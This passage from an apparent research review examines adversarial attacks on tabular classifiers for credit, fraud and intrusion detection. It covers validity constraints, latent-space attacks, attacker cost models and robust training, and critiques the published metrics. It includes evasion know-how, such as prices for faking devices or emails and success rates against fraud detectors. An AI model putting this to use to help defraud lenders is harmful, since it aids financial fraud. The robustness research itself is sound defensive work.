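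To combine the four measures, He and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it reacts strongly to low values, and they wanted a deficiency in any one measure to show up in the total. But low values are good here, so one good value can hide several poor ones. Three poor values of 0.9 and one excellent value of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.04, compared with an ordinary average of 0.68. An attack that changed only categories would have a sensitivity of 0, so it could get an excellent score even if every altered record were an obvious outlier. Taking the worst of the four values would be closer to what they wanted.

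### AURORA's threshold

The robustness tool that Silva and colleagues tested on a network intrusion detector, called AURORA, takes a different approach. It gives less weight to a successful attack when the altered record is too far from the original. The distance D is the l2 distance on the scaled numerical features plus the number of altered one-hot columns, so a switch of category adds 2. The threshold is

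$$T=2C+\sum_j|\text{median}(X_j)|$$

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. With x = D − T, the weight of the result is

$$w=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{0.9\,x}{T} & \text{if } 0<x\le T\\[6pt] \dfrac{T}{20x-10T} & \text{if } x>T\end{cases}$$

The weight falls to 0.1 when the distance is twice the threshold and keeps falling after that. If a record is beyond the threshold and also has invalid one-hot codes, AURORA adds a penalty of CT/10 to its distance for each violation.

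In the intrusion-detection test, the weighting discounted the most absurd results. The unrounded HopSkipJump attack had a distance of 147 against a threshold of 4.03, so it received a weight of about 0.0014. This reduced its share of changed predictions from 81.8% to a weighted 0.12%.

The threshold is much less useful for judging valid records. The detector's two categorical features accounted for 4 of the 4.03. An attack could therefore change both the protocol and the connection state to any other values and still count in full, as long as the numeric features barely changed. The rounded HopSkipJump attack had a distance of exactly 4.0 and kept its full rate of 42.9%.

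The lender's threshold would be even more permissive. If the median customer is 40 years old and earns 50,000 dollars, min-max scaling gives T = 4 + 0.31 + 0.25 = 4.56. Changes to age and income alone can't produce a distance above √2 (about 1.41), so none of them would lose weight. A customer could change both employment type and email provider and add 111,000 dollars of income without exceeding the threshold.

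Scaling the numerical features stops the threshold from depending directly on units such as dollars or years, but the threshold still depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose the lender records the share of the credit limit that each customer has used, and the median is 0.05. If the lender recorded the unused share instead, the median would be 0.95. The distances between records would stay the same, but the threshold would rise by 0.9. Standardizing a symmetrically distributed feature would put its median at 0, so the feature would add nothing to the threshold, however widely its values vary.

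The penalty also misses some invalid records because it applies only above the threshold. If a customer's email provider changes from P to half P and half Q, two columns change and the distance is 2, so this impossible record counts in full. The reported share of changed predictions for the rounded Boundary Attack is also inconsistent with the adjustment, since it rises from 9.4% to 10.2% and a weight of at most 1 can't increase it.

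### Asking people

All these formulas are substitutes for human judgement, so the natural test is to show people altered records. Researchers have done this with images. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 participants saw an original image and its altered version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the difference. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), which reports a study with 35 participants, warns that attacks are often called imperceptible in settings where people can see artefacts.

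For tables, researchers have mostly made assumptions about what people would notice. LowProFool uses correlation weights as a proxy for an expert's attention, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* acknowledges that other definitions were possible. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) came closer to real practice in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* by defining an imperceptible change as one that avoids the fields fraud inspectors commonly check.

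Cartella and colleagues adapted three attacks to this definition and tried them on German Credit. All three succeeded on every record, and they altered 64%, 16% and 16% fewer of the checked fields. They also tested altered transactions on a fraud detection system in use, which accepted 13.6% of the fraudulent ones. This acceptance rate is stronger evidence of a practical threat than a distance on a benchmark, but it does not show whether inspectors would notice the changes.

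None of these studies of tabular attacks asked people to judge altered records, and neither did Silva and colleagues or He and colleagues. We therefore don't know which of the measures, if any, predicts what an expert would notice.

A better experiment would mix altered loan applications with genuine ones and ask loan officers which they would investigate. Copying the design of the image studies wouldn't settle the question, because anyone who sees two records side by side can find the cells that differ. The share of genuine applications that the officers flag would provide the baseline that the outlier test lacks. The officers would also need to say whether each altered applicant deserves the same decision as the original, since a believable application may describe someone with a different risk of default.

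## Which changed records could really occur

A small change can still produce a record that no customer could have. A record is valid if it obeys the encoding and every known rule that links its features, and plausible if it is also not unusual among real records. A norm ball limits only the size of a change, so it can contain records that are invalid or implausible.

Under the earlier rule, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A customer who owes 25,000 dollars on a mortgage and 5,000 on credit cards therefore has a total debt of 30,000. If an attack raises only the total, to 30,200, the record is invalid, but a statistical test for unusual records would probably miss it, because all three values remain ordinary and several real customers may have almost the same figures. The test would probably flag an 18-year-old retired customer who earns 190,000 dollars, because that customer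 is probably unlike anyone the lender has dealt with, even though the record breaks no rule in the table.

Some rules limit how a record can change, not which records can exist. Suppose A has missed two payments, and the lender's own system recorded them. A customer with no missed payments who otherwise matched A would be ordinary, but A has no way to become that customer.

### One definition for both requirements

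Mathov and colleagues put all of this into a single definition. Let x be the original record, y its label, x* the changed record and I the set of immutable features, which the attacker can't alter. The changed record is valid in their sense if

$$P(X=x^*\mid y)>\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad x^*_i=x_i \ \text{ for every } i\in I$$

Here ε is a probability threshold, not the radius of a ball. In their examples, a record fails the first condition because its number of children isn't a whole number, or because its year of birth is later than its year of death. Those two years may each be valid alone even though the combination is impossible.

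With ε = 0, the first condition excludes only records that never occur with that label. A larger ε also excludes records that are possible but rare, and its value is hard to choose. In the earlier table of ten nominal features, a threshold of one in a million would leave fewer than a million of the 10 billion possible records. Adding an eleventh feature spreads the same probability over more records, so the same threshold becomes stricter even though the customers are no more unusual than before.

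The probability also depends on the label. If people who default rarely use provider P, a likely defaulter who opens an account there could fail the first condition, even though anyone can open one.

Mathov and colleagues' attack doesn't enforce the first condition, because the probability is hard to compute. The attack changes one mutable feature at a time, starting with the most influential. Each new value is legal, but the attack doesn't ensure that the values can occur together. On data about home loans, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings, it fooled the neural network under attack for 94% to 99.8% of records, with an average of 2.3 to 5.3 changed features. The altered records also fooled tree-based models in 14% to 38% of cases, or 30% to 61% when the attack chose features by their importance to the tree model. Mathov and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether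 relationships between features survive, so some of the records that fooled the models may be impossible.

### Writing the rules down

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* replaces the probability with explicit rules. These state which features cannot change, each feature's range and type (continuous, discrete or categorical), and how features relate to one another. The attack may make a change only if its l2 norm is at most ε and the resulting record obeys every rule.

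A rule can also refer to a feature's original value. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes network data in which an attacker can add connections but can't reduce their number. No norm can express such a one-way limit, since norms are symmetric.

To follow gradients, the attack needs to know how badly a record breaks a rule. One rule for a table of loans is that the term must be 36 or 60 months and that a customer can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The penalty for breaking it is

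$$\min(|\text{term}-36|,\,|\text{term}-60|)+\max(0,\ \text{open}-\text{total})$$

A record of a 40-month loan to a customer with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 6, with 4 for the loan term and 2 for the accounts. The attack subtracts such penalties from the loss it is trying to raise, so it favours records that the model misclassifies and that don't break the rules.

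The formula treats one month as equal to one account, so the penalty again depends on how units of different features are weighted against each other. The penalty also makes it difficult to move between permitted values. It rises from 0 at 36 months to 12 at 48 months and falls back to 0 at 60, so an attack that takes small steps tends to return to where it started.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses two stages to search for altered records that fool the model and could really occur. The first is a gradient attack called CAPGD, which runs once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball around it, halving its step when progress stalls. After each step, it repairs exact equalities, for example by recalculating total debt from its parts. If CAPGD fails, the second stage runs a slower genetic search called MOEVA. MOEVA combines and mutates a population of altered records,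 keeping those that do best at fooling the model, staying close to the original and breaking few rules.

CAPGD, the gradient stage, was far stronger on its own than earlier gradient attacks. Without an attack, the RLN network recognized 68.3% of the bad loans in a credit dataset. Neither LowProFool, which ignores relationships between features, nor an earlier gradient attack with penalties for breaking rules changed that figure, but CAPGD cut it to 0.2%. Across all datasets and models, LowProFool produced valid, successful attacks from only three original records, compared with more than 6,700 for CAPGD.

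### Robustness with and without the rules

TabularBench, the benchmark from Simonetto and colleagues, applies the two-stage attack to more than 200 neural networks. The five tasks are credit scoring and detecting phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and patients at risk of dying in intensive care. The benchmark also includes results for attacks that don't use the rules. For both kinds of attack, an invalid record counts as a failed attack, and the model is scored as correct.

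These are the accuracies for ordinarily trained networks on phishing addresses and bad loans:

| Network | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: rule-blind attack | Phishing: rule-aware attack | Loans: no attack | Loans: rule-blind attack | Loans: rule-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
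| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

The models look worse when the attack enforces the rules, even though the worst valid record in a ball can't be worse than the worst point in the whole ball. This happens because the rule-blind attack produces records that the benchmark then rejects. On the loan data, it had essentially no valid successes. The high accuracies under this attack therefore reflect a poor search and are not evidence that the models are robust.

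Testing models only with a rule-blind attack can lead to a bad choice of model. On phishing addresses, RLN ranks first under the rule-blind attack, with 90.1%, but fourth under the rule-aware one, while STG moves from third to first. An attacker who knows the rules can evade RLN almost nine times out of ten.

Adversarial training helps some networks a lot, raising TabTransformer's accuracy on the loan data under the rule-aware attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. But the benchmark attacks only the class an attacker wants to escape, so a model can also score well by assigning too many inputs to that class. After adversarial training, TabNet had the highest rule-aware accuracy of the five networks on phishing addresses, 91.8%, but its overall accuracy was 70%. Half the addresses in the data are legitimate, and TabNet recognized over 99% of the phishing ones before the attack, so it must have flagged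 about 59% of the legitimate ones. STG had a rule-aware accuracy of 90.0% and flagged only about 22% of the legitimate addresses, so it is clearly the better detector.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how long the attacker searches. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that, on botnet traffic, RLN kept 94.0% accuracy against a genetic search of 100 rounds, but fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Accuracy measured against one search is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy against a longer one.

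### What the rules leave open

These tests allow only records that obey the rules and lie within an l2 ball, so the problems with the ball's shape and scale remain. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* says it uses the l2 norm because it suits both numerical and categorical features, and sets the budget at 0.5. If one-hot columns hold plain 0s and 1s, switching category moves a record an l2 distance of 1.41, which exceeds that budget. The attack then could not change a category at all, because the rules would exclude fractional categories and the budget would exclude whole switches. Simonetto and colleagues kept l2 because researchers have not compared the proposed alternatives with human judgement or with one another.

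Checking whether a changed record could occur also requires knowing the rules that real records follow. After an extensive review of public datasets, Simonetto and colleagues found only five that met their criteria, which included having known relationships between features. If the list of rules is incomplete, some impossible records count as successful attacks. The rules can also be too strict. In the loan data, each feature must lie between its smallest and largest values in the training set, so an application for slightly more money than anyone had requested before would count as invalid, although it is only unusual.

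### Moving a record in a latent space

An attack can also estimate from the data which records are plausible. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* does this with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds a record from a code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pulls the codes towards a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so that nearby codes should decode to similar records.

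The encoder gives each category a learned embedding, then combines the embeddings with the numerical features to produce a code of 8 or 16 numbers, depending on the dataset. The decoder outputs one value for each numerical feature and a probability for each category. Each categorical feature in the record is set to its most probable category, so it always has exactly one. Another part of the training objective encourages the codes to separate the classes.

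The attack encodes a record as z and looks for a small shift δ that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\max\!\Big(f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\neq y} f_i(\tilde x),\ 0\Big)+\|\delta\|_2^2,\qquad \tilde x = D(z+\delta)$$

where D is the decoder and f_i is the model's score for class i. The first term is positive as long as the model still prefers the correct class y, and the second penalizes large shifts. The idea is that codes close to a real record's code decode to realistic records, in which related features change together.

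The paper compares this with FGSM, using a Mahalanobis outlier test. These are the results for an ordinary neural network:

| Dataset | Success, FGSM | Success, latent attack | Outliers, FGSM | Outliers, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 51.0% | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 98.0% | 100% | 17.8% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 92.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 36.1% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 9.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
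| Electricity | 59.6% | 80.2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| PenDigits (handwriting) | 77.0% | 90.8% | 0% | 5.5% |

FGSM produced no outliers on Electricity, where seven of the eight features are numerical, or on PenDigits, where all 16 are. The latent attack was better at avoiding outliers only on the four datasets with many categorical features. This fits the earlier finding that norm balls are least suitable for categories, though six datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

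On Adult, the latent attack succeeded about half as often as FGSM. On German Credit, its success rate stayed below 14% for all three of the paper's models. German Credit has only 1,000 records, too few to train the autoencoder well. The decoder reproduced 74% of the categories correctly, so on average it got almost three of the 11 categorical features wrong before the attack had changed anything. By the paper's measure, 70.4% of attempts on this dataset with PGD, which works on the original features, fooled the neural network without producing an outlier, against 9.4% for the latent attack.

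Even a good decoder alters records. On Adult, its typical error on a numerical feature was about 0.18 standard deviations. An equal error in the lender's data would change a customer's income by about 5,000 dollars, even without an attack. Three debt columns with separate errors wouldn't add up exactly either, so the decoded record would still need a repair step. The method also doesn't force immutable features to stay fixed.

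The latent attack changed an average of 4.7 of Adult's 12 features, and penalties designed to reduce this number had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the decoder almost never reproduces a number exactly, so Adult's four numerical features almost always change regardless of the penalty.

### How much the outlier rates show

The outlier test measures distance in the autoencoder's latent space. The latent attack keeps its shift small in that space, while FGSM does not use it. Much of the difference between their outlier rates could therefore come from how the comparison was designed, just as LowProFool looked good under the weighted distance that it minimizes.

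For the latent attack, the formula also tests the shifted code z + δ, not the decoded record that an attacker would submit. A code near the centre of the cloud could pass and still decode to a record with contradictory values. The test can also miss problems in FGSM's records, because an encoder that compresses 86 features into 16 numbers has to discard a lot of detail, which might well include a 200-dollar error in a debt total.

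The threshold is doubtful too. For codes of 16 numbers, the paper's formula flags a record whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 26.3. But 26.3 is the threshold for the squared distance, so the distance itself should be compared with 5.1. That threshold would flag about 5% of ordinary records if the codes are roughly bell-shaped, so FGSM's rate of 0% on two datasets suggests that the experiments used 26.3. If they did, the latent attack's true outlier rates are probably higher than the table shows.

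*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* combines success and plausibility by multiplying the success rate by the share of records that aren't outliers. For the latent attack on Adult, this gives 42.6%. The calculation is correct only if successful records are outliers as often as failed ones, but larger shifts probably make a record more likely both to succeed and to be an outlier. If all the outliers were successes, the figure would be 34.5%.

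A better test would use a judge that the attack didn't train with, such as a second model that learns to distinguish altered records from real ones. It should also include unaltered records as a baseline.

The region around a latent code is also a norm ball, but in latent coordinates. As with embedding distances, its scale depends on the training run, so a latent shift of size 1 has no fixed meaning. The training objective includes a term that pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how far the scale can drift, but for Adult this term has a weight of only 0.001.

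### Rare records that an attacker can submit

Suppose a lender's model wrongly approves a record that matches only one honest applicant in 10,000. This mistake barely affects the model's average error, but an attacker who finds the record can submit it every day, however rare it is among honest applicants. A robustness test that excludes rare records would miss this weakness.

One reasonable argument for excluding rare records is that the right answer for a very strange record may be unknown. Nobody has data on how often retired 18-year-olds with incomes of 190,000 dollars repay their loans, so a changed prediction for such a customer isn't clearly a mistake. This is a good reason to set those cases aside for an expert, but it doesn't apply to a record that is rare only because few people use its email provider.

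The other argument is that the lender may screen out unusual applications before the model sees them. The attack must then also pass the screen, much as M-Attack had to avoid a detector. The limit should come from the lender's actual screen and threshold, not from an outlier test chosen by the tester. If the lender has no screen, rare records belong in the test. A screen also flags some honest applicants. If it flags 5% of genuine applications, it sends 50 of every 1,000 honest applicants to manual review.

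The same reasoning applies to some invalid records. If applicants choose their email provider from a menu, no application can be half P and half Q, and a test should always exclude such records. But if applicants type in their total debt and its parts, they can enter figures that don't add up. TabularBench assumes that a monitoring system catches and quarantines records that break the rules. If a lender has no such check, an attacker could submit the record with a total debt of 30,200 dollars.

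## Measuring changes by what they cost an attacker

A fraudster needs the model to accept an altered record and the fraud to earn more than it cost, whether or not the record resembles the original. Kireev and colleagues therefore propose limiting changes by their cost to the attacker instead of their size. Researchers were already describing attacks by their cost in the mid-2000s, but largely switched to norms after the discovery of adversarial examples in image models.

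The argument for measuring changes by their cost to the attacker has three parts. First, attackers don't aim to keep the altered record similar to the original. A fraudster who raises a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars and still gets past the detector has done better than one who raised it by a dollar. Second, some changes take more money and effort than others, so a test should allow every feasible change within the attacker's budget. Third, some attacks earn more than others, so an attacker will spend more on a large payment than on a small one.

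The first step is convincing for fraud, where nobody compares the altered record with an original. If the attacker has to avoid detection, a tester can subtract the expected loss due to being caught. The second step is weaker because someone has to know the prices.

### Budgets and profits

A cost-bounded attacker has a budget ε and looks for any feasible record x′ such that

$$F(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad c(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

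where F is the model's decision, y is the correct label and c is the cost of turning x into x′. A utility-bounded attacker has no fixed budget but wants a profit of at least τ:

$$F(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x')-c(x,x')\ge\tau$$

Here g is the gain from a successful attack. If the attacker can't alter the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each record has its own budget.

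Kireev and colleagues set prices for the changes an attacker can make to a card payment: 10 cents to fake a different device, 20 cents for a new email address and 20 dollars for a stolen card of another type. An attacker who wants a profit of at least 10 dollars won't attempt an 8-dollar payment. On a 25-dollar payment, the attacker can spend up to 15 dollars, which covers the device and the email address but not the card. On a 200-dollar payment, the limit is 190 dollars, which covers all three. A fixed budget of 10 dollars would allow only the device and email changes, whatever the size of the payment.

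Kireev and colleagues tested this on three datasets: 3,400 Twitter accounts, about 600,000 card payments (IEEECIS) and 300,000 home-loan applications (HomeCredit). Their attack repeatedly makes the single change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It succeeded more often and more cheaply than a version of PGD adapted to the same prices. Across all models, its successful attacks cost on average 1.8 times the minimum possible, though the median attack cost no more than the minimum.

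Against undefended models for card payments, the attack succeeded on 45% of records with a budget of 10 dollars and on 57% with 30 dollars, which is enough to buy a new card. The 68% reported for an unlimited budget is puzzling, because all three changes together cost 20.30 dollars, so the 30-dollar budget already covers them. Wider versions of the search succeeded on about 56% of records with or without the limit. Successful attacks on the TabNet network made an average profit of 125 dollars.

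A simple defence is to leave every feature the attacker can change out of the model's input. Those changes then can't affect the model's output, but the model may lose useful information.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with changeable features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For the Twitter data, hiding the features has almost no downside, so a more elaborate defence would add little. For the other two datasets, Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training, with either one budget for all records or a separate budget for each record based on its gain.

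Training with one budget worked against attackers who kept to that budget. It worked poorly when the defender badly underestimated the attacker's budget, for example by training against a 10-dollar budget when the attacker had 1,000 dollars. On home loans, it also gave little protection against attackers who wanted a profit, and one model trained against a 4,000-dollar budget let them earn more than the undefended model did. Training with separate budgets helped against both kinds of attacker, and Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective.

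The size of the budgets may explain part of this result. The home-loan study counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain, as if the attacker never repays any of it. An attacker who wants a 300,000-dollar profit from a 500,000-dollar loan can therefore spend 200,000 dollars, while the largest single budget listed for training was 10,000. A comparison with equal average budgets would separate the effect of spending more on valuable records from the effect of spending more overall.

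A further test let attackers alter the payment amount. Defended models still did better than undefended ones, but training against more demanding limits no longer reliably gave more protection. Each extra dollar of payment cost the attacker a dollar, so raising the amount could help fool the model but couldn't increase the profit. The test therefore provides little evidence about fraudsters who raise a payment from 200 to 2,000 dollars to make more money.

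### Cost matrices

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* gives every categorical feature a cost matrix C. The entry C^{jk} is the price of changing category j into category k. The cost of a changed record is the sum over its features:

$$c(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i(x_i,x'_i)$$

The paper estimates some of these prices from online shops. A yahoo.com address costs 0.12 dollars. An earthlink.net address requires buying internet service, which costs 50 dollars or more. An rr.com address has an infinite price because the provider no longer accepts new users.

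Suppose that P is a free email provider, Q a paid one and R one that has closed to new customers. A cost matrix for the lender might look like this, using the paper's prices for switching between free and paid email:

| Current provider | Change to P | Change to Q | Change to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0 | $10 | impossible |
| Q | $0.10 | $0 | impossible |
| R | $0.10 | $10 | $0 |

These costs don't form a metric because they aren't symmetric. Moving from P to Q costs 100 times as much as moving back, and a customer can leave R but not join it. Costs can also be asymmetric for numerical features. In a dataset of bank-account applications, an attacker can cheaply increase the number of email addresses used on a device but can't reduce it, because the bank keeps the old entries.

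The triangle inequality is less of a problem. If each entry in the matrix is the lowest cost of changing one value to another by any route, going through a third value can't cost less. If a matrix violates the inequality, at least one entry is probably too high, provided that the attacker can actually make the change through the third value.

### A different weighted norm for each record

These prices can be written as a weighted l1 distance on one-hot vectors. For a customer of P, the weights are the row for P (0, 10 and infinity). Switching to Q changes the column for P by −1 and the column for Q by +1, so the distance is 0 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 10 dollars. For a customer of Q, the weights are 0.10, 0 and infinity, so switching to P costs 10 cents.

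The formula printed in the paper multiplies the cost matrix by the starting one-hot vector. This selects the column of prices for changing into the current category instead of the row of prices for changing out of it. The row and column match only if the prices are symmetric. With the matrix above, the formula would price a switch from P to Q at 10 cents instead of 10 dollars.

Fixed weights on one-hot columns can't produce every pattern of distances, as shown in the section on scaling. Weights that depend on the starting category can reproduce any cost matrix, because each row of the matrix is stored separately. But each record then has its own norm instead of sharing one with the whole table, so record B can be within A's budget while A is outside B's.

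For a given starting record, the allowed region is still convex under the simplex relaxation, so Cat-PGD can search it. The earlier method by Kireev and colleagues was cruder and gave every switch within a feature the price of the cheapest one. If any email address costs 12 cents, that method treats the 50-dollar address as costing 12 cents too. In the experiments, the exact prices gave TabNet better accuracy with and without attacks. This is probably because an expensive or closed email domain is good evidence of an honest customer, and a model can keep using that evidence if it is trained against attackers who can't afford the domain.

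Costs for numbers needn't be proportional to the change. Kireev and colleagues give the example of credit piggybacking, where somebody pays to share the account of a person with a better credit score. In their simplified model, each purchase moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so the cost of going from x to x′ is

$$c(x,x')=K\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

where K is the price of one purchase, which they set at 10,000 dollars. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first increase is five times as large. Encoding the score as log₂(1 − x) turns this into an ordinary linear cost.

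### Universal robust embeddings

Tree-based models have no gradients, so Cat-PGD doesn't work on them directly. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* gets around this by training a neural network, then passing its representation of the categories to the trees.

1. The network starts with a vector for each category, including the bins that Cat-PGD uses for numerical features.
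2. With these vectors fixed, the rest of the network trains on unaltered records.
3. With the rest of the network fixed, Cat-PGD attacks the records and the training adjusts only the vectors, so that affordable changes do less damage. Steps 2 and 3 alternate, which makes the training bilevel.
4. Within each feature, the method groups categories whose vectors are close and replaces each group with its average vector.
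5. An ordinary tree algorithm trains on the resulting vectors.

Merging matters because a tree can place a threshold between two values however close they are. If P and Q have exactly the same vector, no tree can distinguish them, so switching between them has no effect, but the tree loses any information about which of the two a customer uses.

The bank-account data lets us check which parts of the method matter. The table gives the accuracy of boosted stumps (sums of one-question trees), first without attacks and then under attack.

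| Merging threshold | Bilevel vectors | Ordinary adversarial training | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no merging) | 74.9% / 48.3% | 74.3% / 48.3% | 74.5% / 49.1% |
| 0.10 | 71.9% / 61.4% | 71.8% / 55.1% | 71.7% / 44.7% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% / 70.9% | 70.8% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 44.7% |
| 0.20 | 68.1% / 67.7% | 70.8% / 53.4% | 68.8% / 47.3% |

Merging random vectors doesn't help, and bilevel vectors don't help without merging. The best threshold here is 0.15, but the paper's main result for these stumps matches the row for 0.20, which is worse on both measures.

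The main experiments allowed attackers to spend 10 dollars on card payments (IEEECIS), 1 dollar on bank-account applications (BAF) and 100 dollars on simulated card purchases (Credit).

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training: no attack / attack | Robust embeddings: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS, LightGBM | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% |
| IEEECIS, random forest | 83.6% / 48.0% | 81.0% / 81.0% |
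| BAF, LightGBM | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% |
| BAF, random forest | 72.3% / 42.8% | 65.8% / 65.8% |
| Credit, LightGBM | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% |
| Credit, CatBoost | 83.3% / 71.7% | 79.7% / 71.9% |

On IEEECIS, LightGBM gained 24.6 points under attack and lost only 1.9 points without one. The trade was less favourable on BAF, where the random forest lost 6.5 points of ordinary accuracy. Using embeddings from a different network, FT-Transformer, reduced LightGBM's loss on BAF from 6.0 points to 2.7. On Credit, CatBoost lost 3.6 points of ordinary accuracy and gained 0.2 points under attack, a trade few lenders would accept.

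All three datasets contain equal numbers of each class, and attackers only try to get fraud accepted. A detector that recognizes every honest payment but misses every disguised fraud would therefore score 50%. Most of the ordinary models on IEEECIS and BAF scored close to that, which suggests that they accepted nearly all the fraud.

The paper also tested stumps trained to withstand plain l1 changes. On IEEECIS, their accuracy was 52.4% without an attack and 11.1% under attack, while robust embeddings scored 66.3% in both cases. If accuracy weights both classes equally, 11.1% means the stumps recognized at most 22% of honest payments, so they were poor detectors even without an attack. The result shows that this l1 method failed on this table, but it isn't a strong test of how much a well-trained l1 defence would lose by ignoring prices.

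A random forest trained without the email and device columns would be a more useful comparison. On IEEECIS, an attacker with 10 dollars can change only those features, since a card costs at least 20. The forest would also be immune to this attacker, and its accuracy would show how much the embeddings preserve.

### Trees that know the attacker's prices

Other methods train decision trees against the attacker directly, without a neural network. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies which values it applies to, how far the attacker can move them and what the change costs. For example, one rule for a table of credit-card customers lets the attacker raise the credit limit by up to 20,000 Taiwan dollars at a cost of 10 units, but only if the limit is below 200,000. The attacker can combine and repeat rules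 as long as their total cost stays within the budget.

An ordinary tree algorithm chooses each question to separate the classes as well as possible. Treant divides the training records into those that stay on the left whatever the attacker does, those that stay on the right, and those the attacker can move across within the attack budget. It counts each movable record on whichever side gives the larger error. It also constrains questions lower in the tree, which could otherwise give the attacker a better option than the one already counted.

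On the credit-card data, with a budget of 60 units for both training and attack, Treant had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.622 and 0.613 for two earlier defences. With a budget of 10 units, the gap was much smaller. Treant had an AUC of 0.765, and the earlier defences had 0.749 and 0.748.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use a simpler description. An expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and each rating corresponds to a maximum change. For a feature with value x, the attacker can reach any value in

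$$[x-l,\;x+h]$$

where l and h can differ. To detect spam on Twitter, for instance, the training can allow larger increases in the number of domain names than in the number of servers, because domain names are cheaper. When the algorithm considers a threshold, it assigns each record that could cross it to the side that makes the split worse.

The best of 19 spam detectors cost 10.6 times as much to evade as an ordinarily trained one. Allowing wider ranges of change during training usually reduced accuracy and increased false alarms, but didn't always make the detector harder to evade. Chen and colleagues therefore tune the ranges, so the final values partly reflect which settings trained well, not only what the changes cost an attacker.

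Separate limits also ignore the total cost of an attack. Suppose an attacker has 10 dollars and each of ten possible changes costs 10 dollars. Ten separate ranges allow all ten changes at once, which would cost 100 dollars. A model that withstands this attack is safe against the attacker with 10 dollars, but it may have lost accuracy to stop attacks that nobody can afford. Chen and colleagues claim that their description can express as much as the rules in Treant, but they leave a total budget for each kind of cost to future work.

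### When the prices are wrong

One objection is that these prices are guesses, and two of the studies above price the same lie very differently. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of claimed income costs the attacker one dollar. The work on robust embeddings assumes that a fake payslip costs about 10 dollars, whatever income it states. Raising A's claimed income from 50,000 to 70,000 dollars therefore costs 20,000 dollars in the first study and about 10 in the second.

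Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on each price. If every true price is at least as high as the estimate, the defender has considered every change the attacker can afford, so a model that withstands all the changes considered is safe. The logic is sound, but low estimates have a drawback. If the lender prices every email address at 10 cents, it throws away the evidence that expensive and closed domains provide.

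Tests in which the defender assumes the wrong budget also show what happens when every price is wrong by the same factor, because halving every price has the same effect as doubling the attacker's budget. Trees that Calzavara and colleagues trained for the largest budget performed almost equally well against attackers with any smaller budget, though they were slightly less accurate when nobody attacked. In the home-loan and card-payment experiments, a defender who assumed too small a budget left the attacker a high profit.

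In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in data from a payment network. They interviewed fraud experts to set the relative cost of each change, on a scale where making every change costs 100. Hiding the network address costs 3, faking the location 4 and replacing the card 33 or more. Training with the attacker's total cost limited to 65 gave about the same protection as training with a limit of 82, partly because both limits allow the same kinds of change. But a model trained with a limit of 30, which rules out new cards, did better against small attacks than models trained with higher limits.

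Errors in individual prices are harder to judge. An attacker with a budget of 10 dollars still can't afford an earthlink.net address if its price falls from 50 dollars to 11, but can afford every switch to a type of stolen card if its price falls from 20 dollars to 10. A lender could first check the prices just above its assumed budget, since small errors there change what the attacker can do. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* leaves the effect of a wrong cost model outside its scope and warns that its exact prices may fluctuate.

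### Shared purchases

Adding up prices can also overstate the cost of an attack. In the Credit data, card type and card brand are separate features, each with a price of 20 to 25 dollars. An attacker can change both by buying one stolen card, but the formula adds both prices. In the home-loan data, six features record whether a person's registered, home and work addresses are in the same city or region, and each costs 100 dollars to change. A single false address could change several of them.

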